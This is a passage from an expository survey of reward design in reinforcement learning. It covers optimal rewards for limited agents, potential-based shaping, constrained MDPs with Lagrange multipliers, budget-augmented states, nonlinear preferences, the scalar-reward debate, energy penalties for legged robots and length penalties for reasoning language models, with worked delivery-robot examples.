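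Sorg searched for the best three reward values, one each for having just eaten a fish, a worm or neither. All the candidates had the right goals, correctly measured, and differed only in their weights, so Sorg was in effect looking for wrong weights that would help the agent. For a fair comparison, Sorg also added the best constant to the true reward, since a constant affects how a Q-learning agent explores early on.

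The agent's lifetime ranged from 1,000 to 50,000 steps, and the designed reward beat the tuned true reward at every length. The agent took up fishing once its lifetime reached 26,000 steps with the designed reward, but not until 40,000 with the true reward. For lifetimes above 40,000 steps, the designed reward kept a lead of about 450, equivalent to 450 fish.

The designed weights look very strange as a description of what anyone wants. For lifetimes of 26,000 steps or more, they reward eating fish highly and penalize eating worms, which stops a half-trained agent from eating its bait. For lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, they give a large reward for worms and a large penalty for fish. An agent could learn to fish in that time but wouldn't live long enough afterward to benefit, so the penalty keeps it from spending time on learning.

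### Shaping that leaves the optimum unchanged

Designers often add rewards for progress to speed up learning, but these rewards are easy to get wrong. Sorg describes a simulated bicycle that Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained with a small bonus for travelling towards the goal. Because there was no matching penalty for travelling away from it, the bicycle went round in circles.

Potential-based shaping, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999, builds in the matching penalty. The designers give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might be higher for states nearer the goal. As Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, set it out, a move from s to s′ then earns

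$$\tilde r = r + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Add up the extra terms over an endless run, with discounting. The potential of each state the agent enters appears once with a plus sign and once, a step later, with a minus sign, and the two cancel. Only −Φ(s₀) is left, where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy's value changes by the same amount, so the optimal policies are the same as before. (In a task that ends, the final state needs a potential of zero.)

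In Marklund and colleagues' example, the agent stayed on the stepping stone forever because it earned a bonus there at every step. Shaping would have been a safe way to encourage it to reach the stone. If the stone has a potential of 10, every other state has a potential of zero, and γ = 0.9, the agent receives 9 for arriving, −1 for each further step on the stone, and −10 for leaving. Its discounted total is 0 whether it leaves at once (9 − 0.9 × 10) or stays forever (9 − 9). The agent is still rewarded for reaching the stone, but it can't gain by staying there.

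Karwowski and colleagues project exactly these potential-based terms out of rewards before measuring the angle between them. A shaped reward can therefore have very different values from the original in individual states and still be at an angle of zero from it.

Shaping gives limited help for much the same reason. Gupta and colleagues note that for Q-learning, shaping amounts to starting with different estimates in the table. They also prove that for policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly, shaping leaves the average update unchanged and can make individual updates noisier. Sorg found that for some limited agents, the best potential-based reward does worse than the best unrestricted reward.

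### When the agent improves

Potential-based shaping remains safe as an agent gets better, because moving closer to an optimal policy for the shaped reward also moves the agent closer to one for the true reward.

The fishing weights have no such guarantee. Sorg compared an agent using the weights designed for a lifetime of 25,000 steps with one using the weights designed for 26,000. The first soon settled on eating worms. The second needed about 12,000 steps to learn to fish, but by step 26,000 it had overtaken the first. Extra time doesn't help the worm-eating agent, because its reward penalises fish. Its weights were the best available for a short life, but they make it pseudo-optimal in a longer one, and it falls further behind with every step. The weights for 26,000 steps misstate the designers' values just as much, but a fully trained agent using them would still fish, as the designers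 want.

For a more capable agent, the value of the altered reward therefore depends on whether the policy that is optimal under it is also optimal, or nearly so, under the true reward. How much the altered reward helped the weaker agent doesn't show whether this is the case. Sorg mentions a human parallel from the economists Samuelson and Swinkels. People who can't reliably tell snakes apart are better off fearing them all, but the fear persists after they are told that a particular snake is harmless.

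Another of Sorg's experiments measured how the benefit changes with ability. An agent searched for worms at the ends of three corridors and could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. Its designed reward included a bonus for actions it hadn't tried recently, which made it explore systematically when food was too far away to plan for. The bonus helped at intermediate planning depths, and at some of them it helped at least as much as planning two steps further. At a depth of 8, the agent could plan its way to any worm and the benefit disappeared. Sorg chose new weights for every depth, so the experiment shows that a strong planner doesn't need the bonus but doesn't test whether a bonus designed for a weak planner would harm a strong one.

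A reward designed for a limited agent may serve a more capable one poorly. In a version where the agent couldn't see the worm from a distance, the true reward led it to search the same place repeatedly, and it ate fewer than one worm per 100,000 steps. With the designed reward, it ate one about every 13 steps. An agent that remembered where it had already looked ate one every 9 steps. The designed reward gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to trying neglected actions. If the agent were given a memory but had the same weights, it might well continue exploring the corridors when it could be eating. Sorg didn't test this combination.

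A safer design ties the extra reward to the limitation itself. In a third environment, the agent's model of the world couldn't represent a dark room in the middle of the map, and with the true reward the agent kept entering and leaving the room on the same side. Sorg added a penalty for visiting places where the agent's predictions had recently been wrong, and an exploration bonus that faded with experience. The agent learned to walk around the room, and the number of worms it ate per step rose from 0.014 to 0.090. If a later version of the agent could predict what happens in the dark, its errors there would shrink, and most of the penalty would disappear without anyone changing a weight.

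Gupta and colleagues automate the choice of weights. An inner loop trains the agent on a mixture of the true reward and the designers' extra rewards, and an outer loop adjusts the mixture according to how well the trained agent does on the true reward alone. If an extra reward does harm, the outer loop can reduce its weight to zero. The mixture is tuned to the inner loop's learning algorithm, so a team that switches to a stronger algorithm would need to run the outer loop again. The method also needs a computable true reward, which designers don't have if they are unsure how to trade off time against energy.

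## Deadlines and budgets that fixed weights cannot express

Tuning the weights, by hand or with an outer loop like Gupta and colleagues', helps only if some set of weights is right. Sometimes none is, because the designers' goal isn't a weighted sum. If a parcel has to arrive by a deadline, a fixed weight per minute can't express what the designers want, because arriving a minute early may be worth nothing extra while arriving a minute late may make the delivery useless.

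### A speed that no weight selects

Suppose the delivery robot has a fourth speed, moderate, which takes 8.5 minutes and 3.2 units of energy. The robot picks one speed for the whole trip. Its designers now want every delivery to arrive within 9 minutes, using as little energy as possible. Slow driving misses the deadline, and moderate uses the least energy of the other three speeds, so moderate is the best policy.

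| Speed | Minutes | Energy units | Meets the deadline | Cost at energy weight 1 | Cost at 4/3 | Cost at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 10 | 2 | No | 12.0 | 12.67 | 13.0 |
| Moderate | 8.5 | 3.2 | Yes | 11.7 | 12.77 | 13.3 |
| Normal | 6 | 5 | Yes | 11.0 | 12.67 | 13.5 |
| Fast | 4 | 12 | Yes | 16.0 | 20.00 | 22.0 |

Moderate has a lower cost than slow only if the energy weight is below 1.25, and than normal only if it is above 1.39, so no weight makes moderate the best choice. It comes closest at a weight of 4/3, where its cost is 0.1 higher than that of either slow or normal.

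On the plot of minutes against energy, the straight line from slow to normal passes through 3.125 units at 8.5 minutes. Moderate lies 0.075 units above that line, so under any fixed weights, either slow or normal has a lower weighted sum of minutes and energy. Alegre and colleagues distinguish the convex coverage set from the larger Pareto frontier, which contains every policy that no other policy can beat on one goal without doing worse on another. Among the four single speeds, moderate is on the frontier but not in the coverage set.

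With a fixed weight, the designers can do no better than normal driving, which meets the deadline but uses 1.8 units more than necessary. If they raise the weight past 4/3 to save energy, the robot drives slowly and is always late. If moderate driving had used 3.1 units instead of 3.2, a weight between about 1.32 and 1.36 would have selected it, but the designers would have had to choose a weight within that narrow range.

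### Limits on averages and limits on every run

If the robot chooses its speed at random, driving slowly on 75% of trips and normally on 25%, its mean time is exactly 9 minutes and its mean energy use is 2.75 units, less than the 3.2 units it uses at moderate speed. But the slow trips each take 10 minutes and miss the deadline.

Whether this is an improvement depends on what the limit is for. A company that rents robots by the minute cares about the average and would prefer the mixture, but a customer waiting for medicine doesn't benefit from another customer's early delivery. The most common formal treatment limits averages, so designers who need a limit on every run can easily end up with the wrong guarantee.

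### The multiplier as an adjustable weight

A constrained Markov decision process keeps one goal as the objective and sets limits on the expected totals of the others. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual form, with J for the expected return, J_C for the expected total of some cost and d for its limit:

$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d.$$

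The standard method replaces this with

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\bigl[J(\pi)-\lambda\,(J_C(\pi)-d)\bigr].$$

The number λ is the Lagrange multiplier. If a policy breaks the limit, a large enough λ makes the bracket as low as one likes, so that policy can't be the answer. For any fixed λ, the bracket is an ordinary weighted reward. In the robot's case, J is minus the energy used, J_C is the time taken, d is 9, and λ is the weight on a minute when a unit of energy has a weight of 1. The switching weight of 4/3 on energy corresponds to λ = 3/4.

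Training alternates between improving the policy for the current λ and adjusting λ, which rises when the policy exceeds the limit and falls when it is below the limit. Suppose the robot starts with λ at zero and, after each delivery, raises it by 0.1 for every minute over 9 or lowers it by 0.1 for every minute under. It drives slowly at first, and each 10-minute trip adds 0.1. After eight trips λ is 0.8, above the switching point, so the robot drives normally. That trip takes 6 minutes, which lowers λ to 0.5. Three slow trips bring it back to 0.8, and the cycle repeats. The robot then drives slowly on three trips in four, averaging 9 minutes and 2.75 units per trip, the same as the random mixture.

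The multiplier never settles. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) interprets it as a memory of how far the agent has fallen behind its requirements. The robot's λ, for example, is one tenth of its total lateness so far. The paper proves that if the updates continue forever, the long-run averages meet their limits with probability one and the average reward comes within ηB²/2 of the best possible, where η is the step size and B is the largest possible difference between a single measurement and its limit. For the robot, B is 5 because of fast driving, so the bound is 0.1 × 25/2 = 1.25 units of energy, although its actual long-run shortfall is zero. The proof assumes that some policy meets the limits with room to spare and that the agent measures its totals without bias.

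It guarantees nothing about any particular delivery, or even about the first eight, which are all late. Engineers also cannot stop the process and keep the latest policy. If they freeze λ at 0.8, the robot always drives normally and wastes energy, while at 0.7 it always drives slowly and breaks the limit.

### Why the right multiplier may not be enough

Even the exact λ gives only the least energy needed to meet the limit, not a policy that achieves it. At λ = 3/4, slow and normal tie, and so does every mixture of them, including mixtures that break the limit. For any λ, the lowest value of energy + λ × (minutes − 9) is a lower bound on the energy used by a policy that meets the limit. At 3/4 this bound is 2.75, which the 75/25 mixture achieves. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues cite a general theorem that, in constrained reinforcement learning, the highest such bound equals the true optimum.

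An unconstrained Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that never randomises, whereas a constrained one may not. In Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' main example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in the middle, between them. From the middle it must move to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the middle. Choosing by a fair coin toss at every step solves the problem, with a third of the time in each place. With fixed weights, the agent instead earns 1 for being in the middle and a region's weight for being in that region. If both weights are below 1, the optimal agent spends half its time in the middle, so the regions can't both get their third. If one region has the highest weight and it is above 1, the agent stays there forever. If both weights are exactly 1, all policies earn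 the same, including those that break the constraints.

One remedy is to train a single policy that takes the multipliers as an input, and to keep updating them while the agent works. In a test on a larger version of the problem, with four regions that needed 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the agent's time, all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements. Another option is to pick at random among the policies saved during training, but storing thousands of neural networks is impractical. Ordinary training can also continue during use, but the policy has to relearn its behaviour whenever a multiplier crosses a switching point. In the three-place example, relearning took about 8,000 rounds of training, during which the shortfall kept growing.

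### Moving a weight to another environment

A multiplier that suits one environment can be wrong in the next because, as Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out, suitable values depend on the environment's transition probabilities. Suppose a company trains the robot on flat streets, freezes the weight on time at 0.8 and gets normal driving. It then moves the robot to a hilly district, where travel times are the same and slow driving still uses 2 units, but normal driving uses 8. The weighted costs are now 10 for slow driving and 12.8 for normal, so after retraining with the same weight, the robot always drives slowly and takes 10 minutes. Keeping the average at 9 minutes would require raising the multiplier to around 1.5.

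The designers still want 9 minutes, and the weight was only a means of getting that on flat streets. If they specify the limit and let training find the multiplier again, they avoid the error.

### Putting the remaining budget in the state

To keep every run within a limit, the agent needs to know how much of its allowance is left. Suppose the robot can change speed on the way, and that time and energy build up in proportion to distance. It can drive slowly for the first three quarters of the route and normally for the last quarter. Every run then takes 9 minutes and uses 2.75 units of energy, so the robot no longer has to make late deliveries to save energy.

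Now suppose a closed gate delays the robot for a minute at the halfway point. The robot has then used 6 minutes instead of 5, and the second half takes 3 minutes at normal speed, so it has to speed up immediately. Without the delay, it could have driven slowly for another quarter of the route. The best speed at the halfway point therefore depends on the time already used, and a policy based only on the robot's position can't give the best speed in both cases.

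*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers et al., 2022) adds the remaining budget to the state and replaces the normal step cost with a large penalty once the budget is overspent. Any standard learning algorithm can then train on the modified environment. If the penalty is infinite and some policy has a finite cost, the optimal policy stays within the budget with probability one. In practice the penalty has to be finite, so the result is approximate.

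In one of their experiments, an agent had to balance a double pendulum under a limit on accumulated safety cost. Two standard methods for average limits learned to be careful from some starting positions and to prioritize the task from others, so they met the limit on average but exceeded it on individual runs. On a simpler pendulum task, all the agents with the budget in their state stayed within it in every test run. On a harder navigation task, these agents still exceeded the limit in a few runs, and in a few others they sacrificed a lot of performance to stay within it.

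Both the penalty and the agent's knowledge of its remaining budget matter. When Sootla and colleagues kept the penalty in the double-pendulum task but hid the remaining budget, the agent became overcautious, left much of the budget unused and did worse at the task. Raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced violations, but some returned at 10,000 or more, which they attribute to numerical problems in training. An agent trained on many different budgets could also adapt to a new one without retraining. The method has so far handled only one budget at a time, and it doesn't prevent violations during training.

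### Preferences that depend on totals

A deadline is an extreme case of a non-linear preference, in which the value of an extra minute depends on the total time. Diminishing returns and fairness are also non-linear preferences. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) gives the example of a taxi that serves two neighbourhoods and has three time steps before it must recharge. It can complete three rides in the first neighbourhood, two in the second, or one in each. One ride in each would have the highest weighted sum only if the second neighbourhood's weight were both at least twice the first's and no larger than the first's, which is impossible with positive weights. Multiplying the two ride totals instead ranks one ride in each highest, since the products are 0, 0 and 1.

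When the objective is the product of the totals, the best action depends on what has already happened. Suppose the taxi can add either one ride to each neighbourhood's total or ten rides to the first neighbourhood's total. Starting from zero, the first option gives a product of 1 and the second gives 0. If the taxi has already completed ten rides in the second neighbourhood, the products are 11 and 100, so the second option is better.

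A policy can also look good on average and fail every day. A taxi that tosses a coin each day to decide which neighbourhood to serve has expected totals of 1.5 and 1, with a product of 1.5. But each day one neighbourhood gets no rides, so that day's product is zero. Researchers call the product of the expected totals the utility of the expected return, and the average of the daily products the expected utility of the return. Peng and colleagues optimise the second, which suits goals that have to hold within each run.

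Their algorithm calculates the best value for every combination of state, accumulated totals and time left, working backwards from the end. It rounds the totals down to a grid to keep the number of combinations finite. They prove that a fine enough grid gives a policy within any chosen tolerance of the best. The running time grows with the square of the number of states but exponentially with the number of goals. With 100 steps and a grid spacing of 1, two goals give about 10,000 combinations of totals and five give about 10 billion.

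The guarantee also requires the preference to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the totals never causes a large change in their worth. A hard deadline of 9 minutes violates this condition, because rounding 9.01 minutes down to 9 makes a late delivery count as on time. The algorithm can still run with such a preference, but the guarantee no longer applies.

Peng and colleagues tested the new algorithm on a simulated taxi with two to five queues of passengers and five measures of fairness. A policy with equal weights scored zero on every measure except the one closest to a plain sum. The new algorithm had the highest average in 17 of the 20 comparisons. In one of the other three, which had two queues and used the score of the worse-served one, the algorithm scored 3.0 and alternating between two policies scored 4.1. In a second environment, an agent collected resources and could take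 up to 2 units of damage without penalty, but faced a steep penalty beyond that. The algorithm scored 3.4 there and the equal-weight policy scored 1.2. These comparisons don't show how well other weights would have done.

The 2025 paper *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* also adds a running total, called a stock, to the state. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) point to stock-augmented methods for goals such as keeping a total within a certain range.

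### Is one scalar reward enough?

A scalar reward is a single number per step, rather than one number per goal. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued in *Reward is Enough* (2021) that maximising such a reward could account for intelligence in general. They held that a scalar can represent weighted combinations of goals, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk, and that a solution to the general problem of maximising scalar reward also solves the special cases.

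Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply in *Scalar reward is not enough* that weighted sums can't reach some of the best trade-offs, such as moderate driving. They regard a list of rewards as the general case, since a scalar is a list of length one. Like Barreto and colleagues, they also want agents to reuse what they have learned when the desired trade-off changes, which is hard for an agent that has seen only the sum.

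The deadline example doesn't settle this, because a scalar reward need not be a weighted sum of minutes and energy. Suppose the robot's state includes a clock, and its penalty is the energy it uses plus 100 if it arrives after 9 minutes. The total penalties are 102 for slow, 3.2 for moderate, 5 for normal and 12 for fast, so moderate is best. Any lateness penalty above 1.2 would give the same result. This reward is still a weighted sum, but with lateness as a feature in place of minutes.

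Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly what such constructions require. They start from preferences between probability distributions over histories, where a history is everything the agent has observed and done. Four classic axioms guarantee that the preferences amount to maximising an expected utility:

- **Completeness:** any two distributions can be compared, even if the verdict is a tie.
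- **Transitivity:** the preferences contain no cycles.
- **Independence:** mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- **Continuity:** a middling option is exactly as good as some gamble between a better and a worse one.

Given the first four axioms, one can reward each step by the amount it adds to the utility of the history so far. But computing that reward may require remembering the entire history. To get a reward that depends only on the latest step, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Under this axiom, putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their utilities by a discount between 0 and 1, so it can weaken a preference but never reverse it.

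Without a clock in the state, the robot's deadline breaks the fifth axiom. Moderate driving is 1.8 better than normal driving, but if both start after a two-minute wait, moderate arrives after 10.5 minutes and normal after 8, which makes moderate 98.2 worse. Adding the clock solves the problem because the robot can then work out the deadline penalty from its current state. The same fix works for a robot that may cross a river by either of two bridges but must return by the other, if the state records which bridge it took on the way out.

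An absolute ban on lateness conflicts with continuity. Suppose traffic makes moderate driving late on 1% of trips, while normal driving is always punctual. With a lateness penalty of 100, moderate driving has an average total of 3.2 + 1 = 4.2, which is still better than 5 for normal driving. With a penalty of 200, its total rises to 5.2, and normal driving is better. However large the penalty, a small enough risk of lateness will be worth taking to save energy. Designers who would accept no such risk have a lexicographic preference, which puts one goal strictly before another. Vamplew and colleagues note that a scalar can't represent such a preference.

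Limits on averages conflict with the independence axiom, and adding a clock doesn't help. Under a 9-minute average limit, always driving at moderate speed is better than always driving slowly, which breaks the limit. If each is mixed half and half with normal driving, the moderate mixture averages 7.25 minutes and 4.1 units of energy, and the slow mixture averages 8 minutes and 3.5 units. Both mixtures meet the limit and the slow one uses less energy, so the preference reverses. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example for constrained problems in general. Szepesvári had raised these problems as a challenge in a 2020 blog post, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) bases its case against scalar reward on the same conflict. In *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021), Zahavy, O'Donoghue and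 colleagues show that a wider class of goals, which includes constrained problems, cannot be formulated with a reward that stays fixed over time.

The two sides therefore disagree less about the mathematics than about which goals are reasonable. People who treat the axioms as requirements of rationality will consider an average limit a badly stated goal, while anyone whose contract specifies an average will find the axioms too narrow.

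The company may be able to restate the contract as a limit on a total. An average of 9 minutes over 1,000 deliveries is a budget of 9,000 minutes, exactly enough for 750 slow trips and 250 normal ones. If the company treats the series as a single run, a scalar reward with a penalty for exceeding the budget can express this limit, provided that the state includes the minutes used so far and the number of deliveries left.

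## Energy penalties in robots and length penalties in language models

Engineers who train walking robots face the delivery robot's problem on real hardware. They usually reward the task, such as moving at a set speed, and subtract energy use multiplied by a weight λ. Developers of language models do much the same when they reward correct answers and penalise long reasoning. Researchers in both fields have varied the weight and measured the results.

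### Too little and too much weight on energy

Peri, Perincherry and colleagues (2025), in *Non-conflicting Energy Minimization in Reinforcement Learning based Robot Control*, trained simulated robots with several values of λ, the weight on the energy penalty. They measured energy as the sum of the absolute torques (turning forces) at the motors, because battery current grows with torque. For a dog-like robot learning to run, weights of 0, 0.001 and 0.01 gave similar task rewards but different torques. At 0.1 the robot crawled instead of running. But 0.1 worked well when the same robot only had to walk, and a humanoid learning to sit did equally well at 0.01 and 0.1. The range of weights that work therefore depends on how much effort the task needs.

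Peri and colleagues trained controllers for the Go2, a four-legged robot made by Unitree. All of them did about equally well at the task in simulation, but on the real robot, the controller trained without an energy penalty took large jumps and failed to complete a 3.7-metre walk. Setting the penalty's weight to zero was therefore a mistake even for a designer who cared only about walking.

*Maximizing Quadruped Velocity by Minimizing Energy* (Mahankali, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested nine weights for the energy penalty on a simulated four-legged robot that had to run straight ahead as fast as it could. The paper used PPO, a standard learning algorithm, and compared it with a constrained method, extrinsic-intrinsic policy optimisation (EIPO).

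| Method and energy weight | Peak speed (metres per second) |
|---|---|
| PPO, 0 | 2.12 |
| PPO, 0.0001 | 1.55 |
| PPO, 0.0002 | 1.49 |
| PPO, 0.0005 | 1.58 |
| PPO, 0.001 | 1.64 |
| PPO, 0.002 | 1.58 |
| PPO, 0.005 | 1.62 |
| PPO, 0.01 | 1.45 |
| PPO, 0.02 | 1.37 |
| EIPO | 2.86 |

Even the smallest penalty reduced the robot's speed by about a quarter, and increasing the penalty another fiftyfold made almost no further difference. The small rise in peak speed from 1.49 to 1.64 probably reflects imperfect training, because for optimal policies a larger energy penalty can never improve the rest of the reward. However, peak speed is only a rough guide to the rest of the reward, which also depends on running straight.

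The first and last rows show that PPO had a learning problem. With an energy weight of zero, PPO trained on the task reward alone and still ended 0.74 metres per second slower than EIPO, so a badly chosen weight can't explain the gap. On rough ground, PPO did badly without an energy term and better with one. Mahankali and colleagues suggest that the penalty may help the robot explore or work out which of its actions earned the reward. So when an energy penalty raises task performance, the designers may have found a weight that helps the robot learn, rather than one that reflects how much energy use matters.

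### Removing the part of the energy gradient that affects the task

Peri and colleagues wanted to stop tuning λ. Their method, PEGrad, works on the gradients, the lists of numbers that tell a learning algorithm how to adjust each parameter of the policy. One neural network estimates future task reward and another estimates future energy use. At every training step, the algorithm does the following:

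1. It computes the task gradient g_R and the energy gradient g_E separately.
2. It subtracts from the energy gradient the part that lies along the task gradient:

$$g_{E\perp R}=g_E-\frac{g_R\cdot g_E}{g_R\cdot g_R}\,g_R.$$

3. If the remainder is longer than the task gradient, it shrinks the remainder to the same length.
4. It adds the remainder to the task gradient and updates the policy.

For example, a policy might have two parameters, with the task improving fastest in the direction (2, 0) and energy use falling fastest in the direction (−3, 1). Adding these gives (−1, 1), which makes the task worse. PEGrad keeps only (0, 1) from the energy direction, so the update is (2, 1) and the task improves as fast as it would have without the energy term. If the energy direction had been (3, 1), PEGrad would still have removed the 3, even though that component would have helped the task.

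An older method, PCGrad, removes the shared part only when the two gradients conflict. Peri and colleagues adapted it to give the task priority, but their version earned almost no reward on four humanoid tasks because the robot saved energy by falling over. They suspect it failed because it lacked the limit on the size of the energy step.

They tested PEGrad on ten simulated tasks: two for a generic four-legged robot, four for the dog and four for a humanoid. The baselines were the adapted PCGrad, the standard rewards and fixed weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, with three training runs each. PEGrad used 64% less energy on average than training without an energy penalty, with comparable task performance. On four of the six tasks with the dog and the generic robot, it reached combinations of reward and energy that no tested weight reached. The experiment can't show why. These combinations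 might lie in a dent in the achievable set, as moderate driving does, the right weight might not have been tested, or training at a fixed weight might have stopped short of the optimum.

On the real Go2, the PEGrad controller drew 19.7% less current than a controller with a hand-tuned penalty while walking, but about 6% more while standing. Outdoors, it drew 24.5% less on concrete and 7.7% less on grass, with two trials for each. These figures measure average current rather than energy per metre, and outdoors the robots sometimes walked more slowly than instructed, so the saving over a fixed distance could differ.

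PEGrad has no weight to tune, but limiting the energy step to the length of the task step is still a choice. It also protects the task only approximately, because a step at right angles to the task gradient leaves the task reward unchanged only if the step is small. And it can't protect anything the designers left out of the task reward. In early experiments, before Peri and colleagues added a reward for imitating natural movement, one policy raised the robot's body as high as possible to save torque and took short, rapid steps, and another walked on two legs and dragged the other two.

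### Making task performance a constraint

EIPO states the priority directly. With J for expected task reward and F for expected energy use, the problem is

$$\min_{\pi}F(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}J(\pi').$$

The maximum on the right is unknown, so the algorithm trains a second policy on the task reward alone and uses its score as an estimate. A Lagrange multiplier on the task reward grows while the main policy scores lower than the second one and shrinks once it scores higher. The balance between task and energy therefore changes during training, which may be why EIPO ran faster than any of the PPO policies.

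On flat ground, EIPO earned more task reward than PPO at every weight Mahankali and colleagues tried. It used more energy than the best-tuned PPO policy at low speeds and about the same at higher speeds. On rough ground, it did better than the tuned PPO policy at speeds above 0.4 metres per second and used less energy. A real robot with the EIPO controller reached about 2.5 metres per second and was still accelerating when the test ended, while one with a PPO controller trained at a weight of 0.01 reached about 1.5. Mahankali and colleagues left out the faster PPO controller, trained without a penalty, because its behaviour in simulation looked unsafe. EIPO still required a starting weight, which they set to 0.005 on flat ground and 0.0002 for the rough-ground and top-speed tasks.

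The second policy is a weak baseline when the task reward alone is too sparse to learn from. A robot arm that earns a reward only once a cabinet is open may never open it. Designers then add hints called heuristic rewards, such as a bonus for moving the hand towards the handle. *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (Lee, Hong and Agrawal, 2024) changes the constraint to suit this case. Its method, HEPO, maximises the sum of task and heuristic rewards, but requires the policy to do at least as well on the task as one trained on the heuristic rewards alone.

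They compared the methods on 29 simulated tasks, most of them manipulation tasks. They scaled the scores so that a random policy scores 0 and the policy trained on the benchmarks' own carefully engineered hints scores 1. The averages below leave out the best quarter and the worst quarter of runs.

| Training method | Scaled task score |
|---|---|
| HEPO | 1.13 |
| Hints only | 0.98 |
| Fixed-weight sum of task reward and hints | 0.84 |
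| EIPO | 0.27 |
| Task reward only | 0.17 |
| Potential-based shaping | 0.02 |

Potential-based shaping, which provably leaves the optimal policy unchanged, came last. The guarantee applies to agents that reach the optimum, and these agents had too little data to get near it. EIPO did poorly because the policy it uses for comparison, trained on task reward alone, was so poor.

To test HEPO on badly designed rewards, Lee and colleagues asked twelve graduate students to write hint rewards for the cabinet task in a short time. HEPO beat PPO with nine of the twelve, and its overall score was 0.94 against PPO's 0.44. One student gave the penalty on the arm's actions a weight of 1, where the engineered reward had 7.5. With the student's reward, PPO scored 0.30 and HEPO 1.68. HEPO largely overcame this misweighting, which arose in ordinary design work, but it also had the task reward to learn from,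 and PPO in this comparison did not. Two other students gave the distance term the wrong sign, which rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet, and no method scored above zero with either reward.

### Strict priority is also a choice of weight

Peri and colleagues describe their goal as using the least energy necessary to complete the task. This still implies a trade-off, in which no energy saving, however large, can justify any loss of task reward.

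If the delivery robot's task reward is minus the number of minutes, a method that puts the task first chooses fast driving, with a regret of 5. Any positive energy weight below 2/7 gives the same result. The vehicle that can choose any speed would never stop accelerating, as with an energy weight of zero. If the task is to arrive within 9 minutes, the method chooses moderate driving, which is what the designers with the deadline wanted.

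So strict priority suits a task reward that levels off. Peri and colleagues' Go2 had to walk at a commanded speed, and once it keeps that speed there is little more reward to gain, so saving energy takes almost nothing away from the task. The reward in Mahankali and colleagues' flat-ground task also levels off, since running faster than the target earns nothing extra. In their top-speed task, however, the reward keeps rising with speed, so a true optimum under EIPO's constraint would use any amount of energy to go another centimetre per second faster. That is right for a race but probably not for a patrol.

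HEPO makes a weaker assumption. Its constraint only sets a minimum for task performance. Once the policy is well above that minimum, the multiplier can fall to zero, and the algorithm then maximises the sum of task and heuristic rewards with a weight of 1 on each. If the heuristic reward includes an energy penalty, energy use is then weighted by whatever coefficient the designers chose.

### Paying language models to be brief

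Reasoning models are language models that write a chain of thought, often thousands of words long, before they answer. They produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token takes computing time. Developers train the models by reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers, and this training tends to make the chains longer.

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, reward a wrong answer with 0 and a correct one with

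$$1-\alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{length}-\text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}\right).$$

The mean and standard deviation come from the model's correct answers to the same question, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The reward for a correct answer is therefore between 1 − α and 1, where α is the weight on brevity and is kept below 1.

They prove that in an idealised setting this penalty can't harm accuracy. If a model can give any answer to any question, the best policy always gives the shortest correct answer, because even a very long correct answer earns more than a wrong one. But real models can't pick out the correct answer in advance, and longer reasoning often improves their chances. With α = 0.4, a very short correct answer earns nearly 1 and a very long one about 0.6, so a quick attempt that is right 65% of the time can earn more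 on average than a slow one that is always right.

Arora and Zanette trained two small open models from DeepSeek, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and set α to 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. With α = 0.1, the larger model's answers on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, shrank from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, and accuracy fell by 1%. With α = 0.2, its answers on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, shrank from about 14,000 tokens to 9,000, and accuracy fell by 2%. With α = 0.4, length dropped quickly early in training and accuracy fell more. Arora and Zanette think the models had no time to adapt.

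In *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*, Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025) test a wider range of weights on the same two models. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 + α/√length, so a higher α means a larger bonus for brevity. They trained only on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, but also tested on the two harder sets. The table shows average tokens and accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter model.

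| α | GSM8K (easy) | MATH500 (medium) | AIME 2024 (hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1,629; 92.6% | 4,141; 92.4% | 12,816; 54.7% |
| 1 | 429; 91.6% | 2,015; 91.2% | 9,301; 55.0% |
| 2 | 325; 92.0% | 1,977; 90.0% | 8,383; 53.7% |
| 3 | 182; 91.2% | 1,744; 90.3% | 10,863; 55.7% |
| 4 | 218; 90.1% | 1,906; 91.3% | 9,058; 55.7% |
| 5 | 291; 91.7% | 2,009; 89.0% | 8,458; 54.0% |
| 8 | 139; 91.9% | 1,362; 88.5% | 9,618; 50.7% |
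| 10 | 133; 87.6% | 816; 78.9% | 7,242; 42.3% |

For α between 1 and 5, the model used far fewer tokens and lost little accuracy, but for α between 8 and 10 it lost a lot of accuracy. On MATH500, its answers shrank by 40% and its accuracy dropped by almost ten points. Lengths don't fall steadily as α rises, so part of the variation is noise from training. AIME has only 30 questions, so differences of a point or two there are meaningless.

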